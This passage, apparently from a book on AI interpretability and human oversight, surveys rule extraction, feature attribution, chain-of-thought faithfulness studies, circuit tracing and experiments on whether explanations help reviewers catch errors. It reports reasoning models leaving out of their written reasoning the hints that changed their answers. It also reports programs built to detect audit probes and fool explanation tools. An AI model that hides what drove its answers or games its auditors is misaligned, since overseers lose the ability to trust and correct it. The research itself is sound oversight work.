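Michie expected people to give up some performance for transparency. In 2019 Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, called this trade-off a myth in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. Her claim is mainly about structured data, that is, tables whose columns have a clear meaning, such as age or blood pressure. She argued that readable models are usually about as accurate as black boxes on such data once people have prepared it well.

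Her main theoretical argument starts from the fact that many different models usually fit a limited amount of data about equally well. If this group of models, which researchers call the Rashomon set, is large and varied, it probably includes at least one that people can read. This is most likely when the outcome depends partly on chance, because then even the best model makes many errors and much simpler ones can match it.

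Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. COMPAS may draw on more than 130 pieces of information, but a list of three rules does about as well. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. Both methods are right only about two-thirds of the time. The example shows that the secrecy and complexity of COMPAS add very little accuracy, but not that a three-rule list is good enough for deciding whether someone goes to jail.

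The argument gives reason for optimism but no guarantee, because a large set of good models might contain no readable one, or the readable one might be very hard to find. Only experiments can settle the matter. Atzmueller, Fürnkranz and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable and interpretable machine learning and data mining*, agree with Rudin that people should prefer readable models where these work well, but they dispute that models can usually be made readable without losing accuracy. They cite large comparisons in which random forests and other combinations of trees were, on average, more accurate than single trees and rule lists.

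This disagreement is partly about which readable models to count. Among these, single trees and rule lists perform worst, and additive models do better. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (2025), Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues compared seven kinds of additive model with seven other common methods on 20 tabular data sets and found no strict trade-off. But black boxes have also improved. In the same year, Hollmann and colleagues reported in *Nature* that TabPFN, a neural network trained in advance on millions of artificial tables, beat the best tree-based methods on data sets of up to 10,000 rows.

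On tabular data, Rudin's claim holds often enough that nobody should assume a readable model will be less accurate, but it doesn't hold everywhere. The result on the data in question matters more than averages over many data sets. A hospital can train an additive model and a black box on its own records and compare them. If they are equally accurate, it has little reason to choose the black box. If the black box is better, the hospital knows how many correct predictions it would lose by choosing the readable model, and can weigh that loss against the risk that the black box contains another rule like the asthma one.

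Images are much harder, because an additive model of a photograph with a million pixels would need a million curves, each relating the answer to the brightness of a single pixel. Nobody could learn anything from such a curve, and its meaning would change if the camera moved slightly. Atzmueller and colleagues point out that good results on images and text often require models with very many parameters. Rudin's group has built image networks that justify each answer by comparing parts of the picture, such as a bird's beak, with parts of known examples. A reviewer can judge whether the examples are relevant, but the network still measures similarity with weights that nobody can interpret.

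General-purpose language models are even harder for a person to review. The pneumonia model has 46 inputs and one outcome, but a language model accepts any text and can produce any text, so there is no table of attributes from which to train a readable alternative. For a narrow task that a few readable rules can handle, people can ask the language model to write a rule list or a short program, check that, and use it instead of the model. For most of what people want from these models, no readable substitute works nearly as well, and people can check only the outputs and any explanations that come with them.

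## Can an explanation make up for knowledge that no one can read?

Most explanations of a black box are post-hoc, meaning that people obtain them after training and that they are separate from the weights that produce its answers. Either a second program studies the trained system and summarises what it does, or the system itself writes an account of its answer. A doctor may find such an explanation sensible, but her approval extends to the system only if the two match. Researchers have spent thirty years measuring how well they do.

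### Growing a tree from a network

The first serious attempts were the rule-extraction programs of the 1990s. One of the best known is TREPAN, which Craven and Shavlik describe in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. It never looks at a network's weights. It sends cases to the network, collects the answers, and builds a decision tree that gives the same answers as far as possible:

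1. TREPAN runs all the training examples through the network and replaces each correct answer with the network's answer. The tree will therefore copy the network's mistakes too.
2. It looks for the test that best separates cases with different answers. Real examples run short further down a tree, so TREPAN generates random cases that satisfy all the tests so far and has the network label them. In the experiments, it considered at least 1,000 cases before choosing each test.
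3. Each test can take the form "at least m of these n conditions". A made-up test for heart disease might require at least two of chest pain during exercise, high cholesterol and age over 60. This is a small point score, and it can replace several ordinary tests.
4. To choose which branch to extend next, TREPAN multiplies the share of all cases that reach a branch by the share of those on which the tree and the network disagree. A branch with 40 percent of cases and 10 percent disagreement scores 0.04, so it goes ahead of one with 10 percent of cases and 30 percent disagreement, which scores 0.03.
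5. A branch ends when the network almost certainly gives nearly every case there the same answer. The whole tree stops growing at a size limit, which Craven and Shavlik set at 15 tests so that people could read it.

They tested TREPAN on heart disease data, two DNA problems, and the voting records of members of the US Congress. For comparison, they trained ordinary decision trees directly on the data with C4.5, Quinlan's successor to ID3.

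| Task | Network's accuracy | C4.5 tree's accuracy | TREPAN tree's accuracy | Agreement between TREPAN tree and network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| Promoters (DNA that switches genes on) | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

The extracted trees were also small. For protein-coding DNA, C4.5's trees had 155 tests on average and TREPAN's had 10, though TREPAN's tests were more complicated.

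Diederich lists four criteria that researchers commonly use to judge extracted rules:

- Accuracy is the share of new cases that the rules get right.
- Fidelity is the share of cases in which the rules give the same output as the network, as in the last column of the table.
- Consistency means that rules from separate training runs of the network classify new cases in the same way.
- Comprehensibility, in this literature, is simply the number of rules and the number of conditions in each. That is a weak stand-in for understanding, given how many students failed to recognise the four-rule definition of "ancestor".

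A tree's accuracy can differ from its fidelity to the network. On the heart data, the tree and the network disagreed about 5.9 percent of 303 patients, or roughly 18 people. Each patient either had heart disease or didn't, so one of the two was right each time, and the accuracy figures imply that the network was correct for 13 of these patients and the tree for 5. A doctor who had read only the tree would have been wrong about what the network predicted for all 18.

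### Where the rules and the network disagree

At 95 percent fidelity, the network's answer differs from that of the approved rules in 5,000 of every 100,000 cases, and nobody has approved those answers. The cases might be scattered and borderline, which would be fairly harmless, or they might involve a group of people with something in common.

Suppose a network wrongly rates pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk, and these patients make up 1 percent of the total. A tree that ignores asthma can still have 99 percent fidelity, and a reviewer who reads it will find nothing wrong. TREPAN is likely to produce such a tree, because its formula favours branches that many cases reach and it may use up its 15 tests before it tests for asthma. It would help to measure fidelity separately on each branch and on each group of patients that doctors worry about, but only for groups that someone has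 thought of.

Diederich's own case study shows how a score can mislead. He and his colleagues trained a support vector machine to detect a particular emotion in business news from the Persian Gulf, then used a second program to learn rules from its answers on 120 articles. The rules matched 98.3 percent of the answers they had learned from. On articles held back from the rule learner, agreement fell to 86.7 percent, and the rules got nearly all the positive cases wrong. Only 8 of the 120 cases were positive, so a rule that never reported the emotion would have scored 93.3 percent.

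Extracting more rules is the obvious remedy, but people may not be able to read the result. Craven and Shavlik accept that some networks may need very large trees for high fidelity. In Diederich's study, one rule for recognising a news topic had eleven conditions, which required word stems such as "oil", "jordan" and "hous" to be rare or absent. A reviewer can understand each condition without knowing whether the rule is right. Extracting rules also doesn't verify the network, as Diederich concedes, and TREPAN only samples the network's behaviour.

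Thrun, in *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, took a different approach, working with ranges of values instead of individual cases. Suppose a unit in a network computes 2a − b and switches on when the result is above 1. If a lies between 0.8 and 1, and b between 0 and 0.5, the result must lie between 1.1 and 2, so the unit is on for every case in those ranges. Carrying such ranges through the whole network can prove that it obeys a rule without exception. But Craven and Shavlik point out that Thrun had no way of finding a short set of rules to check. The rule may also be wrong about patients even if the network always obeys it, and only validation would catch that.

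A simpler way to close the gap is to switch off the network and run the tree. On the heart data, this would lower accuracy by 2.7 percentage points, but the tree would still be 10.8 points more accurate than the one C4.5 learned directly from the data. Rudin has similarly argued that a perfectly faithful explanation would make the black box unnecessary. Extraction seems more useful for building a readable replacement than for justifying trust in the original.

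### Which inputs moved the output

Feature attribution is less ambitious than rule extraction. It takes a single decision and divides the responsibility for it among the inputs.

Suppose an opaque lending program puts a typical applicant's risk of default at 8 percent and Dana's at 30 percent. Dana differs from the typical applicant only in having higher debts and a lower credit score. To divide the extra 22 percentage points between these two differences, an analyst runs the program on two invented applicants. An otherwise typical applicant with Dana's debts gets 14 percent, and one with Dana's credit score gets 18 percent.

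If the analyst changes the debts first, they add 6 points and the credit score then adds 16. If she changes the credit score first, it adds 10 points and the debts then add 12. Neither order is more correct, so she averages the two results for each input, which gives 9 points for the debts and 13 for the credit score. These averages are known as Shapley values. A popular program called SHAP estimates them for models with too many inputs to try every order.

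The result depends on whom the analyst compares Dana with. If the analyst had chosen someone with the same low credit score, the score would have received no points and the debts would have received 12. Neither answer contains a rule that a reviewer could accept or reject for the next applicant. Attribution could have exposed the asthma problem by showing asthma as a factor that lowered a patient's risk, but only if a doctor had looked at the attribution for a patient with asthma.

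Attribution programs for images usually draw heat maps, and experiments support Durán and Jongsma's doubts about trusting them. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues gradually replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, which destroyed what it had learned, and redrew the maps. A map that reflects learned knowledge should change drastically. Some methods passed this test, but the maps from guided backpropagation hardly changed because they mostly traced the edges of objects in the picture. A doctor using such a map would therefore see a tumour neatly outlined even if the network had learned nothing about tumours.

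A method that passes this test may still not be useful for finding flaws. In 2022, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks that relied on shortcuts and tested whether explanations would reveal the shortcuts to someone who didn't know what to look for. The explanations mostly didn't, especially when the shortcut was something like a slight blur instead of a visible object. The methods also sometimes indicated a shortcut that the network wasn't using.

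Developers can even design a program to mislead the tools that explain it. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack and colleagues built programs that judged people by race alone. Attribution tools test a program on artificial variations of a person's data, which often look unlike real data. The biased programs detected these artificial cases and applied a harmless rule to them, so the tools mostly reported the harmless rule. A regulator who receives both the system and its explanation from the same seller would have to allow for the possibility of such deception.

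### What language models write about their answers

Language models can explain themselves in plain English at almost no cost. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer, do so every time. Researchers call this text a chain of thought, and many rely on it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, examined 1,000 papers from 2024 and 2025 that used the technique. In 217 of them, a central claim depended on the text revealing how the model had reached its answer. Among medical papers the figure was 14 of 35. (A language model did the sorting, so these counts are rough.)

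Barez and colleagues use the example of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm. A model asked for the perimeter writes that the third side is 13 cm, adds the three sides and answers 30 cm. They set four requirements for calling such an explanation faithful, meaning that it reports what actually produced the output:

- Each step must matter, so that changing it would tend to change the answer.
- The answer must depend on the steps, and not on something that settled it beforehand.
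- The steps must include every important cause.
- The reasoning must be sound.

The fourth requirement does not fit well with the others, because an accurate report of bad reasoning would fail it. Barez and colleagues partly concede this. A reviewer needs the other three. If someone adds the false statement "5 + 12 + 13 = 32" to the question, and the model answers 32 without mentioning it, the explanation has left out the real cause. A model may also write that the third side is 16 and then use 13 in the final sum, which means it got 13 from somewhere other than the written steps.

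*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) measured how often such omissions happen. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a suggestion from the user that a certain answer was right. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the switch, so a faithful chain of thought would include it. The hint appeared 25 percent of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 percent for DeepSeek-R1. Unfaithful chains of thought were longer than faithful ones, so readers could not treat length as a sign of care. When the researchers trained models in settings that rewarded exploiting a hint, the models exploited it more, but it appeared in their chains of thought less than 2 percent of the time.

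Those models are now old. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on 12 reasoning models with downloadable weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. In the 10,276 cases where a hint changed the answer, the share of explanations that acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's training method predicted this share better than its size did. Models acknowledged users' suggestions 53.9 percent of the time, one of the lowest rates for any kind of hint.

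A jump from 39 to nearly 90 percent between two DeepSeek models would be real progress, but the scoring is uncertain. When Young applied three methods of classifying explanations to the same cases, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. Small differences between models therefore mean little, but scoring alone can't explain the gap between the best and worst models. Even at 90 percent, 100 of every 1,000 answers changed by a hint would come with an explanation that omits the hint, and readers couldn't tell from the text which ones.

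Young also searched for words that acknowledged a hint. They appeared in about 87.5 percent of the models' working text but in only 28.6 percent of the final answers. Young suspects that models suppress the acknowledgement, but final answers may also omit it because they are short and leave most things out. Either way, a reviewer who sees only the final answer will miss most of these acknowledgements.

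Planted hints are artificial, and Barez and colleagues cite a warning that tests that use them can overstate unfaithfulness. An explanation can omit a hint and still report other steps that mattered. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin and colleagues therefore looked for contradictions in models' answers to ordinary questions. If a model says yes when asked whether river A is longer than river B, says yes again when asked whether B is longer than A, and gives a plausible argument each time, at least one of those arguments was not the reason for its answer. They found that reasoning models did better than earlier models but were still not entirely faithful.

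These failures are unsurprising because, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out, training has rewarded models for reaching the right answer, which they can do without following the reasoning they write down. According to research cited in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model cannot solve the problem without it. On easier problems, a model may settle on its answer early and keep writing reasoning that doesn't affect it. A reviewer could test for this by deleting or altering a step and checking whether the answer changes, which is more work than reading the explanation but far more informative.

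### Looking inside the network

Another approach is to examine a model's internal activity instead of what it writes. This is difficult because a single artificial neuron usually takes part in many unrelated tasks. *Circuit Tracing*, a 2025 paper from Anthropic, addresses this with a "replacement model", in which a more readable component approximates part of the original network. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. The replacement model had 30 million features, many of which became active for one recognisable idea, such as Texas. For a given prompt, software draws a graph of how the active features influenced each other and the answer. The researchers then remove minor features and group similar ones by hand.

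When Haiku had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph ran from Dallas to Texas to Austin. A graph of the replacement model is only a hypothesis about Haiku, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it by suppressing Haiku's Texas features and activating its California ones. Haiku then answered Sacramento.

The method can show that a written explanation is wrong. To add 36 and 59, Haiku used one pathway that estimated the total at about 92 and another that calculated the last digit, 5. It combined the two to get 95. When the researchers asked how it had done the sum, it described adding the ones and carrying the 1. Haiku had learned to explain sums by imitating people's explanations, but had learned to do them in some other way.

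A medical example turned out better, because the model's internal steps resembled a doctor's reasoning. Lindsey and colleagues described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, a headache and pain under the ribs, and asked Haiku what other symptom a doctor should check for. It suggested visual disturbances. Features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, had become active although the word was not in the question. When the researchers suppressed them, the model instead suggested asking about loss of appetite, which fits a gallbladder problem, the other diagnosis in the graph. But in another case, about a man with swollen ankles, the researchers could not tell from the graph whether the model was weighing the diagnoses at all.

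Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then they captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. A trained person usually needed one or two hours to understand a graph, plus time to test it. Explaining 1,000 answers would therefore take six months to a year of one person's working time, not counting the roughly 3,000 other prompts that would yield no satisfying insight. Each graph covers only one point in one answer. The researchers warn that their method would quite likely miss a computation that mattered for safety, so finding nothing wrong is only slight evidence that a model is safe.

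Machines can do some of this work. *ADAG* (2026) describes software that traces a circuit, groups its features and describes each group without human help, but someone still has to check whether the descriptions are right. The same problem arises with natural-language autoencoders, which translate a model's internal activity into English. Training rewards a description if a second program can reconstruct the activity from it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* argues that this makes the text good for identifying an internal state but does not require its claims about that state to be true.

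*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such tools help predict what a model will do. In one case, Google's model Gemma explained code that generates random numbers and misstated the range in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the code's "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", Gemma made the error once in 30 attempts, so the misleading names had evidently caused it. For many experiments like this, the researchers gave an AI agent the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked it to predict whether the edit would change the model's behaviour. None of three tools for reading the model's internal activity, including natural-language autoencoders, improved the agent's predictions.

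The tools had worked in earlier tests where researchers planted an unusual behaviour for them to find. In this test, they usually detected both what an edit changed and the behaviour in question, but hardly ever the connection between them. The autoencoder's output included an explicit statement of cause for only 0.6 percent of the edits that mattered. The comparison puts internal methods at somewhat of a disadvantage because it excluded any that intervene in the network, which gave Lindsey and colleagues their best evidence. Still, it suggests that reviewers will often learn more from changing the input and watching the output. Each of these investigations cost only $1 to $2, though it explained one behaviour and not the whole model.

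### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Research on chess has had a more hopeful result. AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's program, learned the game by playing against itself, without human examples. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) set out to find ideas in its network that human players lacked, and to teach players those ideas.

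They represented a concept as a list of numbers, v, that picks out a pattern in the network's internal activity. AlphaZero searches ahead, so for any position there is a line of play it prefers and others it rejects. Schut and colleagues looked for the v that solves

minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻ at every step t

where zₜ⁺ is the network's activity at step t of the preferred line and zₜ⁻ is its activity at the same step of a rejected one. The constraint requires the pattern to be at least as strong along the preferred line. Minimising ‖v‖₁, the sum of the sizes of the numbers in v, keeps the pattern simple.

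Most of the concepts were useless for teaching. Schut and colleagues kept a concept only if an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero could learn it from examples and apply it to new positions, which eliminated 97.6 percent. They then dropped 27.1 percent of the remainder because those concepts could be described about as well in terms of human games. At those rates, about 175 of 10,000 candidates would survive both filters.

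Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then solved puzzles based on a few concepts each. They studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles on the same concepts:

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25 percent to 47 percent. They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and got worse on 2. In one puzzle, AlphaZero's plan involved trading the queen for a knight and a bishop to gain a long-term advantage. Most players learn not to make that trade.

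The study had four participants and no control group, so it is a proof of concept, as Schut and colleagues say. The second set of puzzles may have been easier, or the grandmasters may have started looking for stranger moves. The study also does not meet Michie's ultra-strong criterion, because nobody compared the grandmasters with players who had studied ordinary games for the same time. Still, all four improved, and players of this standard had little room to improve by routine practice. They apparently learned something they could use, whereas Berliner and Day got only "It's in the table" from Thompson's program.

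What the grandmasters learned is harder to ratify than a rule. Nobody gave them definitions of the concepts, and Schut and colleagues admit that their own descriptions may be incomplete. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, so a grandmaster who scored well had learned to agree with the machine. In chess that is acceptable, because AlphaZero is demonstrably stronger than any person and players can test a plan by analysing it. Doctors who learned to agree with a diagnostic program could be learning its errors. The 13 concepts also cover very little of what AlphaZero knows, so learning them would not equip anyone to approve the program.

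### When approving the explanation approves the system

Approving an explanation amounts to approving the system when the explanation is what runs. If a hospital replaces its network with the decision tree extracted from it, the explanation and the system can't differ. A proof that the network obeys a certain rule in every case is nearly as good, but only for that rule.

An explanation can also justify a single answer without being faithful. Anyone can check the triangle's perimeter from the written steps, and if the steps are correct and sufficient, it doesn't matter how the model arrived at 30 cm. The same is true of a mathematical proof. But a reader who approves an answer this way learns little about whether the model's next answer will be right.

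Few high-stakes decisions are like this, because the reasons given rarely prove the conclusion. Suppose a model advises a bank to refuse a loan and cites the applicant's high debts. The debts are high, but the model would have recommended lending to someone with the same debts in a different neighbourhood. A reviewer could confirm every sentence of the explanation and approve a refusal that she would have rejected if she had known that it depended on the neighbourhood. She needs a faithful explanation, and as of 2026 no language model reliably provides one.

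A clinic whose explanation is a set of rules with known fidelity can run the approved rules alongside the network and act without further review only when the two agree. At 95 percent fidelity, they disagree on 5,000 of 100,000 cases, which would take a doctor about 417 hours to review at five minutes each. In the other 95,000, the clinic does what the approved rules prescribe. At the 85.7 percent fidelity that TREPAN achieved on promoters, the review would take nearly 1,200 hours. An air traffic control system often can't wait five minutes for a person to decide. Its designers could have it follow the rules whenever the two disagree, but then the rules would determine every decision, and the network would add nothing.

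## Do people who are given explanations catch more errors?

A doctor who is given a faithful explanation still has to notice when the machine is wrong. Researchers have run many experiments on whether explanations help people do this, but they have often measured how well people understood the model, usually by asking them to predict its output, or how much they trusted it. A reviewer could understand and trust a model and still approve a dangerous mistake, so the only way to tell whether ratification works is to measure how many errors reviewers catch.

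Experimenters also have to count how often people accept correct answers, because a reviewer can catch every error without checking anything, simply by rejecting every answer. A reviewer who accepts every answer isn't checking either, but is exactly as accurate as the machine.

### Apartments with too many bathrooms

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 members of the public. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple model. Some could see how the model worked, including that it added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, while others saw only its predictions. The model used either two or eight attributes, but all versions gave the same predictions for ordinary apartments.

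The researchers also invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $1.05 million for the bathrooms alone, so its estimate was far too high, and a careful participant should have estimated a much lower price.

In the first experiment, people who saw the two-attribute model's workings understood it best, judging by how well they predicted its output. They also said they were slightly more confident in their model than people with the eight-attribute black box were in theirs, though this difference disappeared when the researchers repeated the experiment with lower prices. But people who saw a model's workings were worse at detecting errors, in that they corrected its price for the odd apartment less than people with a black box did.

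The extra numbers probably caused this harm by distracting people from the apartment itself. In the third experiment, participants wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and the harm disappeared. In the fourth, it returned, except among people who saw a message pointing out the unusual combination of rooms. The harm therefore seems easy to prevent. More worryingly, seeing the model's workings did not help people correct its large mistakes in any of the four experiments.

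### Convincing explanations of wrong answers

Several early studies had reported that explanations made people more accurate. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that in nearly all of them the AI was much better than the people. In one, participants spotted fake hotel reviews 51 percent of the time alone and 75 percent with the AI's help, while the AI alone reached 87 percent. The participants could have improved that much by agreeing with the AI more often, without catching any of its errors, and always agreeing would have brought them to 87 percent.

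Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from the American law school admission test (LSAT). On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82 percent of the time and the AI 84 percent. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence reached 89 percent. When the words that had most influenced the AI were also highlighted, accuracy was 88 percent, not a significant difference.

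This average combines two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the LSAT, explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, because they made people more likely to accept its answer either way. On the book reviews, however, explanations improved accuracy by 5 percent when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most of its mistakes were obvious to people.

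Those participants were not experts, but *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reported a similar result with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The clinicians read descriptions of real patients with respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause. For some patients they also saw predictions from a reasonably accurate model, and for others they saw predictions from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. Half the clinicians also got heat maps as explanations.

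| Model the clinicians saw | Change in accuracy, no explanation | Change in accuracy, with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% correct (baseline) | – |
| Reasonably accurate model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the model's heat maps highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density. Although the maps showed the shortcut, some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it. The heat maps recovered only 2.3 percentage points of the lost diagnostic accuracy. The confidence interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so a useful effect is possible, but a hospital couldn't rely on it.

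Results from other medical studies are consistent with this. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. The AI's predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5 to 87.7 percent. Adding heat maps raised it to 88.5 percent, which was not a significant further gain. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* has a positive result, but its participants received only correct advice. They had no errors to catch, so anything that made them agree more with the advice would have looked like a benefit.

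### Better than people alone, worse than the better partner

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, most of which used older kinds of AI. They measured differences in standard deviations so that they could compare results from different tasks. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

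*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on people working with AI, reports that the effect of combining the two depended on which was stronger. The combination outperformed people alone by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 when the AI was better. The review also describes an experiment by Goh and colleagues (2024), in which doctors scored 74 percent on diagnostic reasoning without GPT-4 and 76 percent with it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. These results complicate the case for human checks, because people are most likely to need them on machines that usually outperform people.

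In October 2026, the same team repeated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). AI agents found the papers and extracted 1,955 results from 420 of them, and the researchers checked a sample of 30 papers at each stage. The pattern was much the same. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53, but fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. Only 171 of the results allowed the second comparison.

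Vaccaro and colleagues found that people improved more on their solo performance when the AI gave explanations. This is the best evidence for explanations in a large body of recent work, but it doesn't show that they helped anyone catch errors. If an AI is right 90 percent of the time and a person 70 percent, an explanation that merely persuades her to agree more often will improve her score. Vaccaro and colleagues also call this part of their analysis exploratory, because experiments with explanations may have differed from the rest in other ways.

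### Experiments with newer language models

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, measured error detection directly. In their first study, 27 people solved puzzles that required finding the missing part of a visual pattern. They answered alone, then saw an AI's answer, and then an explanation, which was either a heat map or text by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Their accuracy rose from 37.0 to 49.8 percent when they saw the answer and was 48.8 percent after the explanation, but their confidence rose only after the explanation.

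Logic questions gave a very different result. Eighty people answered ten LSAT questions each with help from ChatGPT-5, and Cohen and colleagues chose questions so that it was right on six and wrong on four:

| What people saw besides the AI's answer | Accepted its correct answers | Corrected its wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| The AI's probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
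| An explanation by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| An explanation by ChatGPT-5 | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

People who read ChatGPT-5's explanations accepted more of its right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones. They were the only group to beat the AI's 60 percent accuracy. The explanations clearly helped, although each group had only 20 people, and those who read them still left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected. On a second set of visual puzzles, people given a language model's explanations corrected only 16.2 percent of wrong answers. This was the lowest rate for any kind of help, though the differences between groups could have been due to chance.

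People's preferences are a poor basis for choosing an explanation format. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations (2026)*, the format that participants rated most helpful also made them more likely to accept wrong answers, with odds 1.73 times as high as for the format they rated second. The second format made people more accurate than seeing the answer alone. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs? (2026)*, 50 participants likewise preferred other formats but detected and located errors better with a simple chain of thought.

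### Tracing a route through a maze

Explanations help with some tasks and not others. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer with less effort than working it out from scratch.

In their main example, an AI names an exit from a maze, and a person has to decide whether it is right. Without an explanation, she can only trust the AI or solve the maze herself. If the AI also draws its route, she can check whether the line goes through a wall.

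Suppose a person needs three minutes to solve a large maze but only twenty seconds to trace the AI's route through it, and the AI is right on 80 mazes out of 100. She can trace all 100 routes in about 33 minutes, then solve the 20 mazes the AI got wrong in another hour. She gets every maze right in about 93 minutes, compared with five hours if she solved them all herself.

Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested this idea on mazes with four possible exits. Their simulated AI was right 80 percent of the time, and when it was wrong its route crossed a wall. In the first experiment, with 340 people, highlighting the route led people to accept fewer wrong answers, but only in the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares). In small mazes, people could easily find the exit without the highlighting. The researchers had also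 predicted a benefit in medium-sized mazes but found none.

A route written in words ("left, up, right") was no better than no explanation, presumably because following it on the maze took a lot of effort. When the highlighting turned blue after the route crossed a wall, people accepted none of the wrong answers, though only 15 people saw this version. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when they earned 50 cents instead of one cent for each correct answer. They therefore seem to weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain.

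The account fits most of the earlier results. A heat map on an X-ray shows where the network found its evidence, but the doctor still has to diagnose the patient herself. Highlighted words can also mislead. If a film review praises the special effects and then calls the film terrible, highlighting the praise makes a wrong "positive" verdict look reasonable. The same type of explanation works well for the question of where Einstein was born, because a highlighted sentence from a trusted source lets the reader check the answer with little effort.

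Whether an explanation helps also depends on the question. If the question is which of three exits is nearest, Fok and Weld expect that showing a route to one of them won't help, because a person would also need the shortest routes to the other two. If the outcome depends partly on chance, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again, no explanation can let anyone verify the prediction when it is made.

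Fok and Weld also sorted 29 published results by whether they judged that the explanation allowed verification. In all five where it did, a person and an AI together outperformed either one alone. None of the other 24 gave clear evidence that explanations helped the pair do this. In three of those, the pair did outperform both, but it also did so without explanations.

The split is striking, but Fok and Weld already knew the results when they decided which explanations allowed verification. They decided that written arguments for LSAT answers did not, yet such arguments later worked well in Cohen and colleagues' experiment. Perhaps ChatGPT-5's arguments were easier to check than the experts'. Participants rated them clearer, at 4.4 out of 5 against 3.7, but those ratings don't measure checking time. Before using Fok and Weld's account to choose explanations, a hospital should time its own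 doctors with and without the explanations.

### When almost every answer is right

People in these experiments saw at most a few dozen cases, and the AI was often wrong. A reviewer at work may see thousands of cases and very few errors, which makes the job harder.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence contradicts it. Margondai and colleagues describe an experiment in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The radiologists were right about 80 percent of the time when the suggestions were correct, but only 20 to 45 percent of the time when the suggestions were wrong. Experienced radiologists were affected too, but less. People can benefit from a machine that is usually right and still copy its mistakes, so this result is consistent with the MASAI trial, where radiologists with AI did well overall.

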